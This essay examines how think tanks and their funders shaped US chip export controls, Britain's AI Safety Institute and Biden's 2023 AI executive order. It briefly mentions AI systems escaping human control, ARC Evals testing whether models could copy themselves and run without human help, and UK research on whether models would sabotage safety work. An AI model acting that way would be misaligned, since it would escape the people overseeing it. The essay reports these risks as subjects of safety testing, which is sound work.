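In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details of Buchanan's White House appointment, based on documents it obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny had hired him through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

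Critics object to CSET's funding from Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's $124 million first funding round in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered the White House. Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep the chip controls. In 2024 Republican Senator Ted Cruz complained about the use of such appointments for AI staff. He named Moskovitz and argued that large AI companies were influencing the Biden administration "from the inside" to shape their industry.

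Buchanan replied that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

The documents show how Buchanan got the job and who paid him, but not that a donor or a company told him what to recommend, and the Examiner acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them. The dates also weaken the charge, because CSET's staff were publishing on chip controls in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so Anthropic's interests can't explain those papers. They could in principle explain the extension to chips in 2021, but there is no direct evidence that they do. Nvidia, the AI company with the most at stake, fought the controls so hard that one NSC official spoke of a "scorched-earth campaign".

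A stronger complaint is that one foundation paid for most of a think tank whose staff then filled several of the posts where the government made this policy. That could give a wealthy donor more say than other citizens even if nobody broke a rule, because the donor helped decide which experts were available when a new president was hiring. The reimbursement doesn't answer this complaint, since it covered only the time Buchanan spent in government.

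The Examiner also says that the Trump administration rescinded the rule restricting chip exports. The administration did rescind a later rule on AI chip sales worldwide, in May 2025, but it left the 2022 controls in place.

### Whether the controls worked

The rule had a large loophole from the start. It applied to chips that were both powerful and quick at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold China modified versions, the A800 and H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those too and switched to a test that included performance density, the processing power per unit of chip area. Buchanan has said they should have used this measure in 2022. Sullivan conceded in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan* that the original test "didn't make sense". The department did not limit high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, until December 2024.

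Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) judged in *China AI and Semiconductors Rise* that, after almost a year, the controls were plainly failing to stop China from making advanced chips. Huawei had just released a phone with a chip that SMIC had made on an advanced 7-nanometre process. Sales of chipmaking equipment to China then rose steeply. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, told Buchanan that they had doubled since the controls. Buchanan and Sullivan both said the alternative was to apply the foreign direct product rule to equipment from the start, as they had to chips, instead of negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese. Sullivan still thinks that bullying allies would have done serious long-term harm, but said he couldn't prove it.

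The policy was therefore strictest on chips, which CSET's papers had recommended continuing to sell, and looser on equipment, which they had recommended withholding. The caution about equipment was consistent with the papers in one respect, since they had always assumed that the allies would join in willingly. In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow, but their restrictions stayed weaker than the American ones.

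Defenders of the controls cite China's shortage of computing power as evidence that the controls work. Sullivan says that China has far less computing power than the United States and its partners, and that the head of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, would call the shortage his biggest obstacle. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told legislators that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, well short of what it needed. Sullivan also argues that China wouldn't campaign against the restrictions if they didn't work. That argument is weaker, because a country can resent paying more for worse chips even while catching up.

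Nvidia says that the controls enriched Huawei and cost American taxpayers billions of dollars "without a single benefit in return". It has an obvious interest in saying so. By its own figures, its revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, though China's share of its sales fell from 21% to 13%. Raimondo, whose department enforced the controls, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects to the premise of the controls. It traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI by restricting hardware, and to a belief that whoever builds the most advanced AI first wins.

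Much of this argument concerns two different goals, slowing China's chipmaking and limiting its AI developers' access to chips. China's factories have advanced further than the officials who wrote the rule hoped, but its AI developers have still been short of chips. Whether the shortage gave the United States a lasting lead is less clear, because Chinese companies released strong models anyway and nobody knows how much better those would have been with unlimited H100s. Buchanan's own defence of the controls is modest. He says they give a government more time, and that it gets no credit for the extra time if it wastes it.

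The Trump administration has loosened the part of the controls that covers chips. It banned sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, then reversed the ban in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. It later allowed exports of the much stronger H200, which Sullivan says should have stayed banned. A speaker at the Council on Foreign Relations called the H200 decision very significant because China is bad at making such chips itself. By early 2026, House Republicans had proposed legislation to challenge the decision, with support from Democrats, Sullivan told The Wire China.

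### The three questions

Some new control on chipmaking equipment would probably have come without CSET. The Trump administration had begun restricting it, the commission recommended going further, and several agencies agreed. It is much less certain that the ban on AI chips would have come. The Treasury opposed it, Commerce was lukewarm, industry lobbied hard against it, and few other people in 2021 thought AI was urgent. The ban needed determined advocates inside the NSC, and most of the known ones came from CSET. McGuire's example shows that Sullivan could have found some elsewhere, so the ban might still have happened, but without CSET's alumni it probably would not have come in Biden's first two years.

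CSET's papers clearly influenced the equipment half of the rule by mapping the supply chain and estimating what a ban would do. CSET's people influenced the chip half more than its publications did. Buchanan says that "the theory was worked out long before" they took office, and that is true of the idea that computing power is important. But they decided to stop selling China the chips only once they were in government, after the evidence about AI had changed. A think tank that had published the same papers but sent nobody to Washington would probably have got a weaker rule, perhaps one that kept China buying American chips.

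The group's largest effect may have been on timing. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, less than eight weeks after the rule, and governments soon wanted to act on AI. An administration without this group might have reached a similar policy in 2023 or 2024. By then Chinese companies could have bought H100s freely for a year or more, although under the actual rule they bought the slightly weaker H800 until late 2023. The Taiwan crisis probably moved the date by weeks or months. Having a plan ready by the end of 2021 mattered more, because without one the administration would have had nothing to publish in October 2022.

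## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. It began in 2023, under Rishi Sunak's Conservative government, as a taskforce meant to help Britain build and use its own AI. That year Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published two reports through Blair's think tank, the Tony Blair Institute. The February report looks like a plan for the original taskforce, and the June report like one for the institute that grew out of it. The exact dates matter here because proposals and decisions in Britain followed each other within weeks, whereas CSET's papers came out more than two years before the chip controls.

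| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The AI Council, a panel of outside advisers to the government, asks for "sovereign" language models |
| 22 February 2023 | Blair and Hague publish their first report |
| 13 March | The government announces a taskforce on foundation models |
| 22 March | An open letter calls for a pause in training the most powerful AI |
| Mid-April | Ian Hogarth's essay appears in the Financial Times |
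| 24 April | The taskforce gets £100 million |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 12 June | Sunak announces that the three companies will share their models |
| 13 June | Blair and Hague publish their second report |
| 18 June | Hogarth becomes chair of the taskforce |
| 7 September | It becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| 2 November | It becomes the AI Safety Institute |

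### A taskforce to build British AI

*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, February 2023) argued that Britain should not depend entirely on outside suppliers for systems such as ChatGPT. It proposed that the government buy "sovereign" AI for public services from a group of British companies and set up an elite public laboratory modelled on OpenAI and DeepMind. It also praised the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines while exempt from normal government procedures.

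Nineteen days later, the UK government announced a taskforce of officials and industry experts to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The announcement was a short passage in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of the country's foreign and security policy. The funding came in April. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the taskforce would follow the Vaccine Taskforce's example, spend its budget on infrastructure and on AI for public services, and start its first pilots within six months.

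All this resembles the February report, most closely in a claim about productivity. Blair and Hague cited research from MIT suggesting that wide use of AI tools in research and development could triple productivity growth. The April announcement made nearly the same claim but left out the words about research and development, so that it seemed to apply to the whole economy. An official may have taken the claim from the report and shortened it. But the research was public, and Matt Clifford, who chaired ARIA, a government agency that funds ambitious research, could have been the source for both documents. The report quotes him in the same sentence as the claim, and by April he was advising Sunak on the taskforce. He also knew of the report, which Clifford (2023) called "important and ambitious" on the day it came out.

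But the idea of sovereign models was older. The AI Council's *The UK Large Language Models opportunity* (2022), a draft memo from December, called on the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in large language models. It gave much the same reasons as Blair and Hague, including dependence on foreign companies and the models' usefulness in public services. The council also wrote to the science minister that month, according to ML@CL's *AI Council*, a page by a Cambridge University research group. The memo mentions a discussion with ARIA planned for January, so Clifford's agency was probably hearing about sovereign models before the February report appeared. The government's wording also suggests a source earlier than the report, since it is closer to the memo's "Foundation Model programme" at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, than to the "general-purpose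 AI systems" in Blair and Hague's recommendation.

Ministers had therefore already heard this request from their own advisers. Blair and Hague may have helped more by making it politically safe. James Phillips, who worked on both reports, told foreign readers that the collaboration was like Barack Obama and Mitt Romney publishing a joint plan. A Conservative prime minister could borrow from such a report without seeming to give in to Labour. Phillips also wrote in *S&T* that the recommendations depended on one another and that the government should take them as a package. The government didn't do so, and in June Blair and Hague were still asking for a procurement agency they had recommended in February.

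### The turn towards safety

In the April announcement, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, described the safety and reliability of AI systems as the greatest capability Britain could develop. But most of the plan was about growth and public services, and Pieters (2023), in a forum post the next day, took faster economic growth to be its main purpose.

By 18 June the emphasis had shifted towards safety. The UK government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, named "cutting-edge safety research" as a key focus for the months before an international summit that autumn. In September the taskforce described its mission as building a team that can "evaluate risk at the frontier of AI". Its first progress report did not mention the public-service pilots.

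Hogarth may have contributed to the change. He invested in AI start-ups and co-wrote an annual review of the field, and in his April essay he warned that "God-like" AI could escape human control and even destroy the human race. According to Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), he wanted AI companies to do more alignment research (work on making AI do what people intend), cooperate more and accept some government oversight. Today in the Markets reports that he also wanted legislators to question the heads of AI labs under oath, and proposed an international research agency modelled on the Cern physics laboratory.

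Hogarth became chair two months later, after agreeing to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them. Sunak is unlikely to have chosen him just to buy chatbots for the health service, so he had probably accepted a good part of Hogarth's argument by June. It is harder to tell whether the essay persuaded Sunak, or whether others did and the essay only brought Hogarth to his attention.

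Those others included the companies. After Sunak's meeting with the three chief executives on 24 May, Downing Street listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. On 12 June, Sunak told a technology conference in London that the companies would give the government early or priority access to their models for safety research. Officials couldn't have tested unreleased models without such a promise. The arrangement also suited the companies, since voluntary testing is less of a burden than legally required testing.

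Open letters from scientists and executives fit the dates less well as an explanation. According to *FrankenTech* (Skidelsky, 2023), the Future of Life Institute published its letter on 22 March, nine days after the government announced the taskforce. The letter therefore can't have prompted the taskforce, though it may have helped to make safety a respectable subject for ministers. A one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war came out on 30 May, six days after Downing Street raised the same worry.

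Pressure also came from inside the department. Donelan recruited Nitarshan Rajkumar, who put his doctorate on hold to join in April and was the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June. In the taskforce's first progress report, Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced many of the bold efforts" to invest in AI safety. This is fairly good testimony, because Hogarth gave a junior colleague credit he could have kept for himself.

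### The laboratory Blair and Hague wanted

Blair and Hague's second report had the same main title as the first, *A New National Purpose* (2023). Macon-Cooney, Phillips and colleagues wrote it, and had begun planning it as soon as the first report came out in February. It treated the taskforce as an existing body and recommended changes, most prominently that its head should report directly to the prime minister. The government had already promised in March that the taskforce would report to the prime minister and the technology secretary, so the only new part of this recommendation was removing the technology secretary from the reporting line, which ministers did not do.

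The report also recommended dissolving the AI Council, on the grounds that the government's advisory bodies had overlooked large language models until ChatGPT made headlines. This was a little harsh on the council, which had made the case for such models two months before Blair and Hague did.

Their biggest proposal was Sentinel, a national laboratory to "test, understand and control" AI. Its scientists would examine advanced models for dangers, find ways to contain them, and invent new kinds of AI that are easier to interpret. They would also warn governments when superintelligence seemed to be no more than two years away, and could help coordinate a slowdown. Within five years Sentinel was supposed to form the core of an international regulator, much like the International Atomic Energy Agency for nuclear power.

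Blair and Hague set four conditions, or "red lines", and warned that Sentinel would probably fail if the government crossed them. The laboratory needed enough money to work at the cutting edge, freedom from bureaucracy, a technical expert in charge, and tight security. They thought it better to fund nothing than to fund something too small to matter globally.

| | Sentinel, as proposed | The taskforce and institute |
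|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Test and control AI, invent safer kinds, grow into a regulator | Test models before and after release, do safety research, share information |
| Budget | Enough to compete, with DeepMind's £1 billion a year as a guide | £100 million to begin with, and a promise of investment until 2030 |
| Independence | Special freedoms, by law if necessary | Part of a government department, under normal Treasury controls |
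| Leadership | A technical expert, such as the head of an AI lab | An investor as chair, a civil servant as director, scientists in charge of research |
| Staff | Leading scientists from around the world | 23 technical researchers by February 2024, more than 30 by May |
| Access to models | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Voluntary |

The two have similar purposes but differ in almost everything else. The government crossed at least two of the red lines, those on money and independence. The taskforce conceded in its own report that it "plays by the same rules as the rest of government", including Treasury controls.

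Even so, the taskforce hired people from DeepMind, Microsoft and several nonprofit safety groups. In 11 weeks, its staff's combined experience in frontier AI rose from three years to more than 50, and by the end of October it had reached 150 years, according to Hogarth's *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Hogarth chose this measure, and it makes the growth look large because the team started from almost nothing, but later staff numbers confirm that the team grew. The taskforce couldn't match the companies' salaries, so it told candidates it would "compete on mission", as Computer Weekly reported. In *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of that year.

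The government probably built something smaller than Sentinel that could operate with less, since testing other people's models costs far less than inventing a new kind of AI. It is also possible, but less likely, that Blair and Hague's conditions were too strict.

It is hard to credit Sentinel with the change of aim, because Sunak had announced access to the models the day before the report came out. Downing Street could have seen a draft, and a summary may well have reached Clifford, who had praised the authors' previous work. But the government could also have found the idea elsewhere. ARC Evals, an American nonprofit, had already tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, to see whether the models could copy themselves and keep running without human help. ARC Evals and the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, became two of the taskforce's first partners. A resemblance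 between Sentinel and the taskforce is weak evidence of the report's influence if both were following what ARC Evals already did.

### Two British safety groups

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) are smaller British organisations that had worked on extreme risks from AI for years. Within days of the taskforce's announcement, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Response to the ‘Integrated Review Refresh 2023’* (2023) criticised the government for consistently treating AI as an opportunity. It said ministers should also recognise AI as a risk, especially in disinformation, cyber attacks and critical infrastructure.

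The centre has a better claim than Blair and Hague to have asked for the change of aim, since it did so three months before their June report. But the response did not propose a testing body, and its examples were more ordinary than the loss of control that worried Hogarth.

Both groups had also criticised a government review of Britain's computing needs for paying too little attention to compute governance, the control of AI through hardware. Blair and Hague repeated the criticism in June, naming both groups as its source, and recommended that anyone who wanted a larger share of the government's computing power should have to show that they would use it responsibly. The smaller groups clearly influenced Blair and Hague, but this does not show that they influenced the government.

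GovAI's most visible contribution was Jade Leung, who had helped to found it. She joined the taskforce from OpenAI in the autumn of 2023 (techUK 2024) and was the institute's chief technology officer by the following May. Unlike CSET's researchers, who took jobs in the White House before it decided on the chip controls, Leung arrived after Sunak had chosen to focus on safety. Her career is therefore evidence that GovAI affected how the institute works, but not that GovAI is the reason it exists.

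In June, Blair and Hague wrote that the government was right to have created the taskforce and gave the Vaccine Taskforce as the inspiration. They didn't mention that their own February report had called for something similar. Think tanks usually claim credit when they can, so the omission is mild evidence that Blair and Hague didn't think the idea was theirs.

### What the institute does now

Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute on 2 November, at the end of the Bletchley Park summit and in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* included endorsements from the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from senior figures at Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Their warm welcome suggests that the companies didn't expect the institute to cause them much trouble. But the institute needed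 access to their models, and the public endorsements made it more awkward for them to withhold that access later.

Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The new name puts more weight on crime and national security. The institute evaluated more than 30 models in its first two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). The government says the institute has the largest testing team of any state-backed AI body.

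In the spring of 2026 the AI Security Institute tested how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyber attacks. The model was the second to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. The institute's researchers also studied whether AI models would sabotage research on AI safety, and in May it agreed to work with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. In June Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on advanced AI. This work is close to the testing and advice that Blair and Hague wanted from Sentinel, but the international regulator they hoped Sentinel would become does not exist.

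### The three questions

Britain would probably have set up some kind of AI taskforce in 2023 even without think tanks. ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, the AI Council had asked for national models, and Sunak had been interested in AI for some time. As chancellor he had commissioned the review of Britain's computing needs, and in November 2022 he announced a scheme to recruit young AI researchers. The February report may have made the taskforce somewhat more likely by giving it support from both main parties.

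The institute is a less certain case. A prime minister with less interest in AI risk, or different advisers, could easily have left the taskforce buying software for hospitals. But Hogarth, Clifford, Rajkumar and the company chiefs seem to have made the difference, and none of them was working for a think tank.

The February report may have influenced the content of the first taskforce, particularly its emphasis on public services, although the AI Council's memo also emphasised them. The June report had little visible effect on the institute. The proposal for Sentinel differed from the government's existing plans in asking for special legal freedoms, a budget to rival DeepMind's and a path to becoming a regulator, and ministers granted none of these. Nonprofit researchers had more effect on the content. ARC Evals and similar groups had worked out how to test models for dangerous abilities,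 and some of the taskforce's first recruits came from them. Without these groups, Hogarth would have had fewer people to hire and fewer tests to run.

The think tanks probably made little difference to the timing. The government was due to publish its foreign policy update in March anyway, which gave it a convenient place to announce the taskforce. The summit then set a deadline for the institute. At most, the February report brought the taskforce forward by a few weeks, if it persuaded officials to include it in the update instead of announcing it later.

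## The 2023 US executive order on AI and RAND's part in it

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, three days before Rishi Sunak launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. Among other things, the order required American companies to tell the government about the most powerful AI models they were training. A researcher at the RAND Corporation had recommended similar measures to the Senate six weeks earlier, and in December Politico reported that RAND had helped write the order. RAND is one of the oldest American think tanks and runs four research centres for the federal government. Its chief executive, the former CSET director Jason Matheny, came to RAND from the Biden White House in July 2022, according to his official RAND biography, *Jason Matheny* (2023).

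### What the order required

Most of the order gives federal agencies instructions on subjects from workers' rights to fake images. The main duties for companies are in section 4.2, which applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons.

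Developers had to report what they were training or planned to train and how they protected that work from attack. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they guarded those weights, and the results of their safety tests. Until the Commerce Department wrote a more precise definition, these duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Such a cutoff, based on the computing power used in training, is called a compute threshold. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

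An executive order can't create new legal powers, so Biden relied on existing ones. For the reports, he used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Commerce later explained in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of military equipment were coming to depend on AI models, so the government needed to know who was building them and how reliable and secure they were. For cloud computing, Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and a national emergency over foreign cyber attacks, so the order's checks on cloud customers covered only foreigners.

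Section 4.4 dealt with synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone with the parts of a dangerous virus. The executive order directed the White House science office to write a framework for screening DNA orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research then had to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

### Six recommendations, line by line

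Jeff Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House before both joined RAND. On 19 September 2023, he gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Several concerned frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. One included a know-your-customer rule, which requires a business to verify its customers' identities, as banks must.

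| Alstott's recommendation | Sections 4.2 and 4.4 of the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Owners of large clusters, such as those with over 10,000 advanced chips, must report them | Owners must report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second | Adopted, with a higher threshold |
| 1. They must also secure the clusters | No such duty | Absent |
| 1. They must verify customers who run very large computations | Commerce must propose rules for foreign customers | Weakened |
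| 2. Developers must protect frontier models from theft, perhaps those above 10^26 operations | Developers must report how they protect models above 10^26 operations | Weakened from a duty to a report |
| 3. Frontier models must pass independent assessment before, during and after training, and unsafe ones could be held back | Developers must report the results of their own tests | Weakened to a report, with no power to hold a model back |
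| 4. Companies and government get a legally safe way to share safety problems | No such arrangement | Absent |
| 5. Suppliers of synthetic DNA, and of machines that make it, must verify their customers | A framework encourages suppliers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must use suppliers that follow it | Weakened |
| 6. Suppliers must screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers screening of sequences, but sets no length | Weakened |

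Senator Ted Cruz overstated the overlap when he later wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations". Five of the six subjects appear in these two sections, but none of the recommendations was adopted in full, and only the one on reporting clusters became a firm duty. Alstott had asked for duties on theft and testing, but the order required only reports, so a company with weak security could have complied by describing it accurately.

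The biggest gap is in the third recommendation. At the hearing, published as the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023), Alstott said the government should check models and give "a green light or a red light" to their release. Biden's order gave no official that power. This omission doesn't show that the White House disagreed with Alstott, because he was speaking to Congress, which can create new duties. He told the senators that no agency had clear authority to stop the release of an AI that would predictably kill millions of people. The Defense Production Act let Biden collect information about dangerous models, so he asked for that information.

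The two documents also set very different thresholds for clusters. Alstott didn't say which chip he had in mind, so comparing them requires some assumptions. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (This excludes the speedup from skipping zeros.) Ten thousand H100s can therefore perform about 10^19 operations a second. The order's threshold was ten times higher, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. It would be equivalent to about 50,000 H100s with 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, or to more than 300,000 of the older A100s with 16-bit numbers.

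Alstott's cluster would need at least 116 days to perform 10^26 operations, while a cluster at the order's threshold would need about 12 days. A company could therefore train a model that it had to report under the order, using a cluster too small to require reporting.

The documents do share one specific figure, 10^26, which Alstott described in his testimony as several times the size of any model yet trained. But he and the White House could both have taken it from earlier research, so the match is weaker evidence of RAND's influence than it looks.

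The recommendations on DNA were even less distinctive, since Gregory Allen of CSIS and Dewey Murdick of CSET, who testified alongside Alstott, also spoke in favour of better screening.

### What Politico reported

RAND also had a more direct way to influence the White House. In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that its staff had shaped parts of the order. He had obtained a recording of a meeting at which other RAND employees criticised the organisation's work on AI. Some feared that RAND had become a vehicle for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. Many effective altruists worry about an AI catastrophe. Schreckinger interviewed Bordelon about these findings in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023).

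Cruz gave more detail from the Politico article in a letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). He wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND was helping to draft it. He also wrote that RAND's senior information scientist (the post Alstott held) and several colleagues had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for section 4.

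RAND said it had made initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions. Its spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, described sharing research and expertise with policymakers as part of RAND's purpose, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that being the "initial recommender" for key provisions made RAND an "influence operation" rather than a source of technical help. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated the remark. In 2025 a RAND spokesperson gave a narrower account in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that researchers had provided expertise "in response to requests from policymakers".

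These statements can all be true. Matheny could have told his staff about work he took no part in, and officials could have asked RAND for ideas as well as wording. If RAND suggested the cluster reports, it may be the reason they were in the order, but they would probably have been there anyway if officials already wanted them and asked RAND how to define a cluster. The 2023 statement about initial recommendations favours the view that RAND suggested them, and it is fairly credible because RAND made it while critics were accusing it of having too much influence. Successive drafts of the order would be better evidence than the statements.

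If RAND was supplying drafts that autumn, Alstott's testimony may also have reflected what was already in them. The order came only 41 days after the hearing. The similarity between the testimony and the order would then show what RAND was telling the White House in private, not that anyone there acted on the testimony. His ideas predated the hearing. In April 2023 he had emailed a proposal for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said the document was not yet final.

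### Grants and fellowships

That email comes from an earlier Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. It was about spending on AI policy by Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder.

Open Philanthropy made three large grants to RAND that year, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The first, in April, was $5.5 million for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund, according to *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The second, in May, was $10 million for biosecurity. The third, in October, was $10.5 million, which Matheny divided among the training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies and another research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging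 Technology Initiatives* (2023).

The grants total $26 million. Politico's figure of more than $15 million covers the first two, and the $16 million in Cruz's letter matches the first and third. The October grant came too late to have paid for much of the work on the order.

RAND says its rules stop any funder from influencing its findings. Bordelon thought the influence was less direct. In his account, Open Philanthropy often specifies little beyond the subject it wants researchers to study, but so much money for one subject makes people in Washington reluctant to question it publicly. Matheny's opinions probably did not come from the grants, though. He was already urging effective altruists to take government jobs in a 2017 speech, and Open Philanthropy said it gave the first grant partly because his earlier work had impressed it.

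Open Philanthropy also provided nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows placed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had effectively created in 2022. More than a dozen AI fellows worked in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading the work on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, had a fellow in their office, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for advanced AI. The Senate Commerce Committee, on which Cruz was the senior Republican, had also taken a fellow, whom it later hired full-time.

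Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that it did not choose fellows for their views on AI risk or send them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued ideological diversity.

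The fellows in Congress may have influenced legislation, but they can't explain an order written in the White House. The order also left out the licensing part of Alstott's programme. Licensing was what critics of the network worried about most, and they thought only the biggest AI companies could easily cope with it.

### Cruz's letter

Cruz wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024, less than two months before a presidential election in which Kamala Harris was a candidate. His partisan letter calls Harris the "AI Czar", complains about "woke" safety standards and treats the order as a continuation of a campaign to censor social media. Sections 4.2 and 4.4 of the order contain no rules on what people may say online.

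It has factual problems besides the claim about the six recommendations. Cruz described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He wrote that Matheny sat on the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but VentureBeat had reported that Matheny's term would end in December 2023.

But Cruz cited public sources for his main points about RAND, including the testimony, the order and the pages describing the grants, so readers can check them. He was also right to ask Matheny what RAND had done on the order and which of its people had advised the government about it. He gave RAND two weeks to answer.

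### Who else shaped the order

The administration was already developing the order two months before Alstott testified. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a fact sheet dated 21 July, mentioned this work and announced that seven companies had promised to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, to share information about risks, and to protect unreleased weights.

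These promises cover much of Alstott's second, third and fourth recommendations. Sella Nevo, who directed a RAND centre on biological threats and new technologies, told VentureBeat that the order's provisions on model weights came from the promises, and that the centre had known nothing about the order. The government could also check whether developers were keeping their promises by making them report their security measures and test results. The promises are therefore a good rival explanation for that part of section 4.2. They do not explain the reports on clusters, the compute threshold or DNA screening, because none of these is in the fact sheet.

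White House staff could have supplied the first two. Ben Buchanan, whom Matheny had brought into the White House from CSET, became Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023. He had already worked on computing power and did not need RAND to tell him that large clusters were worth watching. His ties to Matheny make it hard to separate RAND's influence from that of officials who had long shared its views. For DNA screening, the order refers to existing government guidance.

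Biden's senior staff had their own reasons to act. *The Man Behind Biden’s Sweeping AI Order* reported that Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff in charge of AI strategy, met Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two of Harris's colleagues that spring. NBC News reported that Barack Obama sent suggestions to Reed and others through the summer and autumn. Biden told his staff that they couldn't "move at a normal government pace". *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) also reported that Biden watched a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI at Camp David, and that Reed said the film had given Biden more to worry about.

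Labour and civil rights groups also pressed the White House, with different concerns. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met officials, and in June Biden told advocates in San Francisco to take as long as they needed. Safety and security is the first of the order's eight principles. Others concern workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, and neither the testimony nor Politico's reporting gives much reason to credit RAND with those parts. The order also builds on the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, co-written by Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who was one of the sharpest critics of Open Philanthropy's network.

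### The revocation and the order of June 2026

Commerce used its new power quickly, sending a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning the most powerful models. In September it proposed replacing the survey with quarterly reports. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, shows that the department kept both the 10^26 threshold for models and the 10^20 threshold for clusters.

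Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Like Biden when he issued it, Trump could act without Congress. A law of the kind Alstott had asked for would have been harder to repeal.

Some of the work outlasted the order. The pilot of the National AI Research Resource continued, and the figure of 10^26 reappeared in state legislation. The future of the government's AI testing institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, looked less certain. *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) described the alarm at reports of cuts there. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In remarks quoted by The Daily Signal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said it would evaluate commercial AI systems and keep them secure.

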